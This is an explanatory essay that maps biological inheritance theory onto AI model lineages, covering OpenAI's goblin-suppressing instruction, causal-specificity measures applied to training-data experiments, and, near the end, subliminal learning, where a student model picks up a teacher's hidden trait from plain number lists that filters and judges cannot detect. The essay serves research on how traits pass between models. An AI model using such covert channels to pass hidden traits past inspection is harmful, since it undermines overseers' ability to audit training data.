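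PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* quotes the instruction OpenAI added to stop GPT-5.5 in Codex from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the model to mention creatures freely. Someone who judged inheritance by the finished product would wrongly conclude that the habit had died out, because the instruction only suppresses it.

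For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing the creature words. Doing both is a sensible way to get rid of goblins, but if they disappear from the next model, that alone won't show whether the reward or the data had kept the habit going.

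## Jablonka and Lamb's four kinds of inheritance applied to model lineages

OpenAI's goblins could have reached GPT-5.5 through reused answers, a reward or copied weights. Calling all three "inheritance" hides how differently they work. *Précis of Evolution in Four Dimensions* (2007), the biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb's summary of their 2005 book, offers a way to compare them by dividing heredity into four dimensions: genetic, epigenetic, behavioural and symbolic. Jablonka and Lamb wrote about living things, so applying their scheme to AI models is an extrapolation.

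### The four dimensions

Sickle cell disease is a standard example of genetic inheritance. One changed letter of DNA alters one amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and causes severe anaemia. Even here the outcome depends on other genes. Some Bedouin Arabs have the changed letter but only mild symptoms, because they also carry an unusual version of a different gene.

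Epigenetic inheritance passes on variations that don't depend on differences in DNA sequence. For example, some mice have yellow coats, grow fat and tend to get cancer, and their offspring inherit the degree to which they show these traits. That degree correlates with how many small chemical groups, called methyls, are attached to a particular stretch of DNA. Changing the mother's diet during pregnancy can change both the number of methyls and the pups' traits.

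Behavioural inheritance works through social contact. In parts of England, tits learned to open milk bottles, and the habit spread quickly. Inexperienced birds learned from experienced ones that the bottles contained food, but probably worked out how to open them on their own.

Symbolic inheritance, which only humans have, works through language, mathematics and other systems of signs. Writing is the clearest case, since it can go unread for generations and still inform whoever finally reads it.

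The divisions between the four kinds aren't sharp. In their book, Jablonka and Lamb classed substances that a mother passes to her young through the womb or in milk as behavioural inheritance, but in the summary they classed them as epigenetic. They admit that neither choice is entirely satisfactory.

### How the four compare

Jablonka and Lamb compared inheritance systems in two tables, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inheritance Systems* reprints. The condensed version below includes one epigenetic and one behavioural system. Chromatin marks are methyl groups and other chemical marks on DNA and the proteins around it.

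| System | Dedicated copying? | Passes unexpressed information? | Organisation | Variation biased towards some variants? | Variation planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Yes | Yes | Modular | Generally not | No |
| Epigenetic: chromatin marks | Yes, for methylation | Sometimes | Modular and holistic | Yes, often | No |
| Behavioural: learning without imitation | No | No | Holistic | Yes | No |
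| Symbolic | Yes, several systems | Yes | Modular and holistic | Yes | Yes |

A dedicated copying system, such as the cell machinery that copies DNA, duplicates information regardless of what it means. A young tit has no such system for copying a habit, so it has to reconstruct the habit from what it sees and tries. Protevi's outline of *Evolution in Four Dimensions* includes the book's analogy that passing on genes is like copying a musical score, while passing on traits is like reproducing performances of it.

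Unexpressed information has no visible effect on the individual that carries it. A gene can be passed on without being expressed, but a bird can't copy a habit that no other bird displays. Information is modular if its units can change independently, as letters of DNA can, and holistic if they can't.

The last two columns come from a table on directed variation. In it, Jablonka and Lamb also ask whether development filters variation before it is passed on, and whether variation can change the conditions of selection.

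The condensed version makes the epigenetic and behavioural groups look more uniform than they are. Some epigenetic differences persist as self-sustaining chemical loops, which are holistic, have no dedicated copying system and can't pass on unexpressed information. Imitation is modular and probably has a copying system.

Copying and reconstruction can also occur in the same channel. The symbolic system includes several ways of copying, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012), Jablonka and Lamb hold that learners reconstruct what they receive in light of its meaning and their own history. A student, for example, doesn't duplicate a textbook the way a printing press does. Susan Blackmore argued in a commentary on the summary that exact copying is gradually replacing reconstruction. People change gossip when they retell it aloud, but the internet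 copies it almost perfectly, and its meaning affects only what people choose to pass on. Developers' files fit her argument well, but training is a form of reconstruction because a new network has to learn from the copied text.

### Weights as genes or as a body

One obvious mapping treats the weights as the genetic channel and the data as the environment. It suits fine-tuned copies because software copies the weights without error, and the weights can hold abilities that no user has brought out yet. New data resemble a new habitat to which the copied network adjusts.

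The mapping fails when developers copy the adjusted network. August Weismann held that changes in body cells can't reach the germline, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Fine-tuning has no such barrier, because developers copy the same weights that training changed. Plants are a closer comparison than most animals. Jablonka and Lamb point out that plants repeatedly form their germline from body cells, so an epigenetic state that arises as the plant grows may sometimes pass to the next generation.

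This mapping also counts data as only part of the environment, even when a developer trains successive models on the same curated dataset. A successor trained from scratch inherits nothing through the genetic channel.

The rival mapping treats the code and configuration as genetic and the weights as the body that develops from them. A configuration file lists the settings for a training run, such as the number of layers in the network. This mapping suits models trained from scratch, because the files exist before training and the weights result from it. The same files produce different networks when the seeds differ, much as genetically identical animals differ from one another.

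But developers often start a new model from old weights, and in those lineages the weights, supposedly the body, carry most of what is inherited. Calling the training data "food" is also a problem, because it hides how specific the data's effect is. The same code can produce a model that writes French or one that writes Finnish, depending on the text used to train it. Counting data as part of the genome fixes this, but the genome then includes millions of web pages that nobody wrote for training models.

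Comparing the configuration to genes and the finished model to a body raises a further difficulty. Engineers read the model's test scores and edit the configuration in response, so information about the body flows back into the genes, a process for which biology has no general route.

Each mapping requires a single resource to do everything DNA does, so it fits one form of descent and fails for another. DNA is copied exactly, can carry information without expressing it, stores information in modules, and changes mostly without direction. AI developers use several resources that combine these properties differently, so it is more useful to score each resource on these properties than to decide which one to call the genes.

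### Scoring five resources

The scores below are judgements based on how developers build models, not experimental results. A "written specification" is a document that describes how a model should behave or how to build it.

| Resource | Copied or reconstructed? | Can unexpressed information pass? | Modular? | Directed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Copied exactly | Yes, including abilities no prompt has brought out | Yes in storage, mostly not in effect | Yes, because training moves them towards a target |
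| Configuration files | Copied exactly | Yes, including options that are switched off | Mostly, though some settings interact | Yes, when engineers choose the changes |
| Training data | Text copied, lessons reconstructed | Yes, including documents that one run skips and a later run uses | Mostly in storage, less in effect | Yes for curated sets, much less for web pages |
| Distilled behaviour | Reconstructed by the student | Partly, depending on what the teacher supplies | Partly, since developers can select answers by topic but style comes with them | Yes, through the choice of questions and answers |
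| Written specifications | Text copied, meaning reconstructed | Yes, including rules that nobody has applied yet | Partly, since one rule can change but its meaning depends on others | Yes, because people plan them |

The split score for weights comes from two meanings of "modular". Jablonka and Lamb count DNA as modular because its letters can change independently, and the numbers in a weights file can too. In 2001 Sterelny set a stricter condition, one of nine that he thought an inheritance system should meet to support continued evolution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each unit or small group of units should affect only one or a few traits. Weights mostly fail this condition because a trait such as politeness normally depends on many weights that also affect other traits.

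James Griesemer and colleagues replied to Sterelny that several inheritance systems might meet his conditions together even if none meets them alone. This seems to describe AI development well. Configuration files are easy to change one setting at a time but hold little information, while weights hold a great deal but are hard to edit for a single trait.

The score for distilled behaviour depends on the method. A student that trains only on written answers normally can't acquire a trait unless the teacher displays it. If the student also learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, it receives information about answers the teacher would hardly ever give. Experiments on distillation can test whether written answers also pass on traits they don't visibly show.

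Configuration files and specifications most resemble symbolic inheritance. Distilled behaviour most resembles behavioural inheritance and, like a bird's habit, can spread outside the line of descent, for example to another company's model.

The weights, which people are most inclined to call genes, have more in common with methylation marks than with DNA. Dedicated mechanisms copy them, and they can carry unexpressed information and change in response to specific conditions, although nobody plans their individual values. The likeness is limited, because methylation regulates the activity of an underlying DNA sequence and a weights file has no equivalent of that sequence. Epigenetic differences also tend to be less stable than genetic ones, whereas a stored weights file doesn't degrade.

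### Is directed variation the rule?

Biologists who call mutations random may mean that the same change doesn't occur in many individuals, that particular conditions don't cause particular changes, or that changes don't tend to help the organism. Jablonka and Lamb separate these claims, and all three have exceptions. When two plant species hybridise, specific parts of their DNA can change in repeatable ways. Some bacteria under stress seem to mutate faster in particular genes, which improves their chances of survival without guaranteeing a useful mutation.

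In AI development, directed changes look more like the rule than the exception. Hugging Face built a mathematics dataset to improve SmolLM2's poor scores in mathematics. Updates within a training run are also unlike blind mutations, because the program calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss.

Some variation is still blind. Random seeds, rounding and faults like the one in SmolLM3 produce differences that nobody chose. A change can also be directed with respect to one trait and blind with respect to another. OpenAI used a reward to encourage playful language, and the goblins were a side effect.

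Directed changes still need selection, because engineers can be wrong. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that it expects to help, and only four raise the model's scores. The team's knowledge may have given it a much higher success rate than random edits would have had, but it still needed testing to identify the 16 changes to reject.

Biologists have a similar disagreement about how important selection is. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued that selection acting on undirected mutations remains the fundamental process in evolution even if epigenetic inheritance occurs. Jablonka and Lamb replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this neglects processes in which conditions induce hereditary changes that selection then acts on. For AI, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's view is implausible within a training run but more plausible for changes to the training recipe, especially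 if a team tries settings at random and keeps the best. Deciding between the two views would require records of failed changes as well as successful ones, and developers seldom publish the failures.

Directed variation also makes resemblance weaker evidence of inheritance. Two companies that respond to the same benchmark may produce similar models even if neither took anything from the other. Kevin Lala and colleagues, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that the purpose of inheritance in organisms may be to prepare offspring for the conditions they are likely to face, with similarity "just a side-effect". Developers also keep what they expect to work in the next model and don't usually want a copy of the last one.

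### Whether inheritance divides into systems

Scoring resources one at a time assumes that inheritance divides into separate systems or channels. Griffiths and Gray regard any such division as at most a convenient idealisation.

An inheritance system, in Jablonka and Lamb's sense, is a way of storing and transmitting information. A channel is a route that information takes between generations. Nuclear and mitochondrial DNA belong to one system but travel by two channels. Similarly, a teacher model's answers can reach a student model through a fine-tuning set or a later web crawl. The answers are stored in the same form in both cases, but a developer who blocks one route may leave the other open.

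The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons for Griffiths and Gray's position. Inherited resources depend on one another for their effects, persistent resources such as sunlight don't fit the idea of a channel, and channels aren't statistically independent carriers of information. Griffiths and Gray also think biologists learn more by studying the resources together. Some of these reasons also apply to AI. A configuration file does nothing without software that can read it, and trained weights depend on their tokenizer. Developers also tend to change data and recipes together, so a model's dataset often reveals its recipe.

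Griesemer and colleagues replied in 2005 that inheritance channels can be physically, chemically or biologically distinct without being statistically or causally independent. Jablonka and Lamb likewise distinguish inheritance systems by mechanism and function, and claim only that they are partly autonomous. On this view, weights and training text are separate channels because developers store and transmit them differently, even though each affects what the other does.

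The two sides may be closer than this suggests. In *Genetic, epigenetic and exogenetic information*, Stotz and Griffiths themselves write of "three heredity systems" that play complementary roles in development: the genetic, the epigenetic, and what they call the exogenetic, which covers everything outside the first two. This is hard to reconcile with a complete refusal to count systems. It is compatible, though, with Griffiths and Hochman's weaker claim that non-genetic inheritance matters mainly because it evolves together with genes as part of one developmental system, rather than in a parallel process.

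The weaker claim is that the mechanisms may be separate, but their contributions probably can't be studied separately. This is partly an empirical question. Suppose a team trains models on every combination of two datasets and two recipes, with several seeds for each, and measures how often the models use bullet points. With recipe X, switching from dataset A to dataset B raises the rate from 20% to 60%. If the same switch raises it from 30% to 70% with recipe Y, the switch adds 40 percentage points with either recipe, and it makes sense to describe the data's contribution on its own. If the switch instead lowers the rate from 30% to 10% with recipe Y, the data's contribution can't be described without naming the recipe.

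For a channel to be separable, researchers should therefore be able to change what passes through it while holding everything else fixed, and the effect should be similar across a reasonable range of recipes and other resources. Having its own file is not enough. To count as a channel of inheritance, it should also carry the difference into later generations. For example, the extra bullet points should return if the team trains another model from scratch with a new recipe and keeps dataset B, and disappear if it goes back to dataset A.

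## Experiments that change one training ingredient at a time

The main argument against parity is that, although all inherited resources are causes, some control the outcome much more finely than others. Weber (2016), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, compares a dimmer with a toggle switch. The switch only turns the light on or off, while the dimmer also sets its brightness. If genes are like dimmers and most other resources are like switches, biologists have a reason to single out genes that doesn't depend on treating them as blueprints or programs. Researchers can test this idea in AI models by changing one training ingredient, keeping the rest fixed and training again.

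### Specificity in bits

The philosopher James Woodward defined this kind of control in 2010, adapting an idea from David Lewis. A cause is specific to its effect if it has many possible states, each state leads to one state of the effect, not too many states lead to the same one, and the cause can produce most states of the effect. Baxter (2019), in *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate*, gives the example of a refrigerator dial with six settings, each producing a different temperature. The dial would be less specific if settings 3 to 6 all produced the same temperature, and useless if setting 3 produced a different temperature every day.

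Woodward's definition doesn't give a way to compare two causes that both have some specificity. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure based on Shannon's theory:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

C is the cause and E is the effect. The hat means that someone sets C by intervention rather than just observing it. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits:

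H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

This comes to log₂ n if E has n equally likely states. Specificity is therefore how much setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect, on average. If all settings are equally likely, the refrigerator dial has log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and an on-off switch has 1 bit.

Changing one ingredient at a time matters because ingredients often change together. Suppose every company that trains on a certain dataset also uses a certain architecture, the layout of the network. An observer could then predict a model's traits from its architecture, even if swapping the architecture wouldn't change those traits.

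### The fruit fly example

Fruit flies have a gene called *Dscam*, whose protein sits on the surface of nerve cells and seems to affect how they interact. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, then cuts out some sections and joins the rest, a step called splicing. Cells can splice *Dscam* RNA in 38,016 ways, each of which can produce a different protein. If all the variants are equally likely, splicing has log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits, of specificity for the protein. The DNA has 0 bits, because every nerve cell in a fly's brain has the same *Dscam* gene.

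The gap is much smaller in the other cases Griffiths and colleagues calculated. Humans have two related genes with three splice variants each, which gives splicing 1.6 bits and DNA 1 bit. For a whole class of vertebrate proteins that help cells stick together, with about 100 genes and 150 variants of each, splicing has 7.2 bits and DNA 6.6.

The figure of 15.2 bits is an upper limit. Neves, Zucker and colleagues (2004), in *Stochastic yet biased expression of multiple Dscam splice variants by individual cells*, had already found that cells favour some variants over others. If only 1,000 variants were at all common, and all equally common, splicing would still have about 10 bits.

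### Which variation counts

DNA scores 0 in the fly's brain only because the calculation uses the states of the cause that occur in an actual population. One could instead count every physically possible state, or some set of relevant possibilities.

Weber (2017) thinks the actual variation in a population is the wrong range to use, because the result depends too much on which population one picks. The example in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* is the cells that turn into red blood cells, which make only haemoglobin. Their DNA contributes no actual variation, but it does the same job as in other cells.

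Counting every possible variation, by contrast, can overstate how specific a cause is. Molecules called transfer RNAs match each triplet of RNA letters to an amino acid. If someone could replace a cell's transfer RNAs after every step in building a protein, they could make any protein of that length from the same gene. No cell works like that, but counting the possibility would make transfer RNA about as specific as DNA.

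Weber therefore counts only "biologically normal" interventions, meaning changes that a natural process such as mutation could cause and that the organism could survive. A change to one gene usually qualifies, but changes to transfer RNAs do not, because they would corrupt proteins throughout the cell.

An average gene would have about 1,440 bits of specificity if every possible sequence counted, but Weber doesn't need that number. He takes a protein of 333 amino acids and allows any two of them to change:

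log₂[(333 × 332 / 2) × 20²] ≈ 24.4 bits

This is well above the 15.2 bits for splicing, which he thinks can't rise in the same way. If the cutting enzymes recognised different signals, the *Dscam* RNA probably wouldn't contain them, so splicing would stop rather than produce new variants.

The argument about transfer RNA is convincing, but the comparison with splicing is fragile. With one substitution instead of two, the same method gives 12.7 bits, which is less than splicing. *Dscam* is about six times as long as Weber's average gene, and at that length one substitution gives about 15.3 bits, almost the same as splicing. Weber also treats all double mutants as equally likely. If only one copy of the gene in a million had a double mutation and the rest were identical, the DNA would have less than 0.0001 bits. He could reply that he is measuring what might easily happen rather than how often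 it does, but then the result depends on which changes he counts as easy.

### A worked example with datasets

The same measure can describe model training, though none of these philosophers used it that way. A team might have eight datasets, four architectures and ten learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and five of the ten rates are so high that training breaks down. The team describes each finished model by a profile of traits, such as its tone and its strongest subjects. It varies one ingredient at a time, choosing each of its settings with equal probability, and keeps the others at settings that work.

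| Ingredient | Settings | Distinct outcomes | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 8 | 8 profiles | 3 bits |
| Architecture | 4 | 1 profile | 0 bits |
| Learning rate | 10, of which 5 fail | 1 profile or failure | 1 bit |

The learning rate has more settings than the dataset but less specificity, because it only determines whether training succeeds. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, explores whether specificity can explain why biologists call some causes instructive and others permissive. In this example, the dataset is instructive and the learning rate is permissive.

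If the company instead always uses the same one of the eight datasets, the dataset drops to 0 bits, like the DNA in the fly's brain, while the learning rate stays at 1 bit. This reverses their ranking, although training works exactly as it did before.

The ranking can also reverse while all eight datasets are in use. If the team picks the dataset and the learning rate at random, half the runs fail, and the dataset can't be identified from a failed run. The dataset's specificity therefore falls from 3 bits to 1.5, while the learning rate's stays at 1. If nine of the ten learning rates fail, the dataset's specificity is only 0.3 bits, below the learning rate's 0.47.

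The result depends just as much on which effect the team measures. If they measured memory use instead of traits, the four architectures might give four different results, and so have 2 bits of specificity, while the datasets might have none. A 64-bit seed could have up to 64 bits of specificity for the exact weights but little or none for a model's general manner.

### Three datasets and two architectures

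*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest real comparisons, with over 6,000 checkpoints. The researchers trained models of about 420 million weights on three datasets: C4, a set of filtered web text; FineWeb-Edu, which concentrates on educational web pages; and a version of The Pile, a mixed collection, without copyrighted material. Some models used the architecture of Meta's Llama, a transformer. Others used Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The researchers also included models that other developers had published.

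They didn't simply ask which model was best. For each checkpoint, they plotted the loss on ordinary text against the loss on the correct answers to test questions. As a model trains, its checkpoints trace a curve:

L_test ≈ K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses a model trained on that dataset can reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. The researchers then changed an ingredient, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve or a new one.

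Changing the dataset moved the curve a long way, while changing the tokenizer or the architecture generally moved it only slightly. Model size, the amount of text the network takes in at once, and settings such as the learning rate made hardly any difference.

The table shows the average loss on the test questions (lower is better) for the larger of the two model sizes compared, after about 8 billion tokens of training.

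| Dataset | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted material | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

By simple arithmetic, the dataset accounts for about 98% of the variance among these six figures, the architecture for less than 1%, and the interaction between them for the rest. But most of the dataset's share comes from FineWeb-Edu's advantage over the other two. The Pile and C4 differ by only 0.05 with Mamba and 0.10 with Llama, less than the 0.16 gap between the two architectures on FineWeb-Edu.

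The Pile and C4 have similar averages but different strengths. C4 gives lower losses on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects (3.73 and 3.76, against 4.14 and 4.18 for The Pile). The Pile gives lower losses on MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects (4.51 and 4.46, against 5.04 and 5.33 for C4). Each dataset therefore produces its own profile with either architecture, much as in the worked example.

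Architecture still has some effect, though. On the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss after training on FineWeb-Edu is 5.27 and Llama's is 5.73. A pair of smaller models trained on the same data shows a similar advantage for Mamba.

The design also deliberately excludes one large effect of model size, which is that a bigger model normally reaches a lower loss and so moves further along the same curve. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that size has a negligible impact, they mean its impact on the curve, not on how good the model is. Data could determine the curve while size and architecture determine how far along it a company can get on a given budget.

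The researchers lacked the resources to train every combination of dataset, tokenizer and architecture, so they compared models that differed in only one of the three. They also excluded runs that used Adam, an optimiser (a rule for adjusting the weights), because most of those runs failed to converge. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare finished models, but it leaves out a choice that affects whether training succeeds. If half the runs had used Adam and only those had failed, the choice of optimiser would have carried 1 bit of information about whether a run converged.

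Ingredients other than data may also shift the curve. One group of published models fell noticeably off it, perhaps because they used the same weights in their first and last layers. The researchers also cite work from 2024 in which making a network deeper as it trained changed how its loss translated into accuracy. They write that other architectures are unlikely to change the result. That seems too confident, because they tested only three, and two of those (GPT and Llama) are closely related.

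### Twenty-five data recipes

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of data, with 1,050 models trained on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds each. Some recipes used the same collection with and without Reddit or computer code, and others filtered the same web pages more or less strictly. All the models followed settings from Ai2's OLMo project, so the experiment shows how much the choice of data matters within one family of designs, but it can't compare the effect of data with that of architecture.

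Twenty-five equally likely recipes could have at most log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits, of specificity. The real figure for test scores is almost certainly lower, because scores also vary by chance from run to run. For some recipes, the standard deviation between runs of the largest models was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also found large differences between seeds at 1.3 billion weights. If two recipes' scores differ by less than this variation, a single run of each can't reliably tell them apart.

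The ranking of the recipes was fairly stable across sizes. In about 80% of pairs, the recipe that scored better in models with 150 million weights was also better for the largest models. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so that is about 240 correct predictions, compared with about 150 from guessing. Some of the roughly 60 errors are probably noise, but in others the better recipe may depend on the model's size.

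How well small models predict the better recipe also depends on the test. Tiny models were enough for the easier part of ARC. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only useful predictions came from partly trained copies of the largest models.

A dataset could therefore enter a model lineage because it did best in a small test like these, even though another dataset would have done better at full scale.

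### Crossed experiments

*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) reports an experiment with 175 Arabic language models of 150 million weights each. The researchers trained one model for each combination of seven amounts of text, from 25 million to 2 billion tokens, five learning rates, and five levels of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing too large. The amount of text explained 58% of the variance in loss, the learning rate 4%, and weight decay almost none. Another 37% came from the interaction between the amount of text and the learning rate, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other.

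A share of variance measures how much of the spread in results disappears once someone sets the cause, which is similar to what a number of bits measures. The 37% can't be assigned to either ingredient alone. It grows as the analysis includes more of the badly chosen learning rates, so part of it probably comes from runs that went wrong. By the test of separability, the amount of text and the learning rate make only partly separate contributions.

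This experiment varied the amount of Arabic text the models received, but not the kind. Its largest collection was 80 times the size of its smallest, so a team's choice between 1 billion and 2 billion tokens would probably matter much less.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyses experiments on detecting vehicle collisions rather than on language. Architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores and the other settings explained 6%, but some architectures had many more runs than others. When the researchers took ten runs from each of 11 groups, architecture's share fell to 50%. On a second set of collision data, with only 31 runs, it was about 75%.

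These results don't contradict *LLMs on the Line*. When the task and its data stay fixed, data can't explain any differences, just as it can't in the company that uses only one dataset. "Architecture" may also cover more here than the network's layout. One of the options was V-JEPA 2, which Meta released already trained on video. If the experiments started from those weights, some of the effect attributed to architecture comes from the inherited weights and the data used to train them.

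### Normal changes in a laboratory

Weber's two conditions need some adapting to fit AI. No natural process changes a training recipe, unless faults like the one in SmolLM3 count as mutations. The closest equivalent is a change that developers might ordinarily make and that leaves the rest of the training process working.

This rules out comparisons with training ingredients no developer would build, such as a tokenizer that changes its numbering after every token. Such a tokenizer could turn any text into any other text of the same length. In theory, it would be as specific as the training data, much as transfer RNA is as specific as DNA.

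The second condition is harder to apply fairly. Failed runs are normal in a laboratory, and leaving them out hides the causes that act as switches. Weber has a similar problem with lethal mutations. He allows DNA changes that kill the organism as exceptions, but excludes changes to transfer RNA because a cell couldn't survive them. He argues that losing one protein's function is much closer to normal life than losing a stable genetic code. That's plausible, but it makes normality a matter of degree. In AI, anyone who leaves out optimisers that ruin a run should also leave out datasets that do.

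Baxter rejects the restriction to natural changes even in biology, arguing that biologists learn a good deal from artificial ones. For example, Peter Schultz's laboratory engineered transfer RNAs that let cells put unusual amino acids into their proteins. In Baxter's view, the relevant range of changes depends on what a research programme is trying to explain, and philosophers need to settle that range before they compare bits. Baxter's view suits AI better than Weber's rule, because every planned change to a training recipe is artificial.

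To explain why a new model resembles the last one, we need to consider what would have happened if the developers had made another choice that was open to them. Looking only at actual variation is not enough, because an ingredient that never changes has 0 bits of actual specificity, yet may be what keeps the models alike. The range of choices open to developers may be narrow. C4, The Pile and FineWeb-Edu differ from one another more than a company's data collection usually changes from one year to the next, so experiments with them may exaggerate the importance of an ordinary data update.

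These experiments may also underestimate the effect of architecture, because earlier researchers had already discarded most of the designs that learn badly, leaving ones like Llama and Mamba. If the discarded designs were included, architecture would look more important, though mainly in determining whether a model learns well at all.

### Traits other than loss

The loss on test answers is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of whether a model is polite or tends to mention goblins. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve also behave alike. *Physics of Language Models* warns that perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, is an unreliable guide to a model's abilities when used alone.

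Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied the probabilities that models give to particular words, a measure closer to behaviour. They tested over 1,400 checkpoints on over 110,000 tokens of English. The checkpoints covered three architectures and two datasets, with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Three properties of a word explained up to 98% of the variance: how common it is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. All the models went through similar phases, relying on longer and longer sequences of words as training continued.

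Neither the dataset nor the architecture seems to have much specificity for this pattern of development. This may be partly because both datasets are largely English. A model trained on Finnish would assign very different probabilities to the same English words, even if it learned Finnish in similar phases.

Post-training probably has more influence on a model's manner. OpenAI's reward for playful language is a likely cause of the goblins, and comparing pretraining datasets would not have revealed it. A suitable experiment would combine several datasets with several post-training methods, use more than one seed, and measure tone, formatting and refusals as well as loss. None of the experiments above does this. The language-model experiments also compare models that began with random weights, so they can't show whether data or copied weights have more influence in a fine-tuned lineage.

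### Whether specificity refutes parity

Large differences in specificity refute the strongest reading of parity, that all developmental resources contribute in exactly the same way, but few people hold that view. According to Baxter, most philosophers of biology, including some once associated with parity, now accept that biologists are sometimes justified in singling out certain causes. They still disagree about which causes and why.

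The no-dichotomies reading holds up better, because specificity comes in degrees. Weber argues that a continuum of specificity replaces the old division between information-bearing causes and ordinary ones, though he denies that this means accepting parity. Both sides can be partly right. If DNA is near one end of the continuum and nearly everything else is clustered at the other, the gap may be as useful to biologists as a sharp boundary.

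The parity argument's claim that no test puts genes in a class of their own is harder to defend, at least for proteins. Within the range of changes Weber counts as normal, DNA and the RNA copied from it do stand out as causes of protein sequence. Frédérique Théry objected that this changes the subject, because the parity thesis concerns the whole organism. Weber answered that a special role in making proteins is enough, since making proteins is part of development. That answer seems inadequate, because a gene can determine every amino acid in a protein and still have only slight control over a bird's song. Likewise, fine control over an AI model's test losses doesn't guarantee fine control over its manner.

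The argument from specificity is a much weaker objection to extended inheritance, because Griffiths and Gray never required an inherited resource to have fine control over development. Vitamin C is part of the primate developmental system, although it acts largely as a switch. A primate with too little develops scurvy, but above a certain amount, more makes little difference. A workable learning rate could likewise be part of an AI model's developmental system, even if it had only 1 bit of specificity.

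## Experiments in which one model is trained on another's output

Comparing datasets shows how much the training text matters, but not how a particular trait passes from one model to the next. To study that, researchers train a student model on a teacher's output and test whether the student picks up traits of the teacher that the output never mentions. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can, and called the effect subliminal learning.

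### Cats in lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. The researchers give a model a standing instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and throw away any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. This student never receives the instruction about cats.
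4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "cat".

The student often names cats far more than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues later produced it for several other animals. In one of their settings, the share of Qwen's answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

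Cloud and colleagues searched the lists for clues that any reader might spot, partly by having other language models judge the lists, but couldn't identify the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) illustrates such a clue with a cat-loving teacher that writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives.

### Why a shared start helps

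Cloud and colleagues argued that, under certain conditions, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights will move towards the teacher whatever the data are about. A simplified version needs only one small training step. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change Δ_T gives the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of derivatives showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

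Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η |JΔ_T|²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, even if it only ever copies numbers.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows why the student's starting point matters. Its preference for owls is u + v, and its score for writing the number 87 is u + 2v. Raising each of the teacher's weights by 0.1 increases its preference for owls by 0.2 and its score for 87 by 0.3. A student that computes both quantities the same way is then trained only to match the 0.3 increase. Gradient descent raises u by 0.06 and v by 0.12, because v has twice the effect on the score, and the student's preference for owls rises by 0.18. A different student, whose score for 87 is u − 2v, gains the same 0.3 by raising u by 0.06 and lowering v by 0.12, so the same training reduces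 its preference for owls by 0.06.

This argument shows that shared starting weights can be enough for transfer, not that they are necessary. The evidence that they might be necessary was that Cloud and colleagues had failed to get transfer between models with independent starting weights.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is an accident of the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the link consisted of meaningful associations, like the one between cats and nine, the noise should have suppressed it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence for accidental connections, though it doesn't show that they are the only way transfer happens.

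### Disputes over the training method

LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Nothing transferred under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

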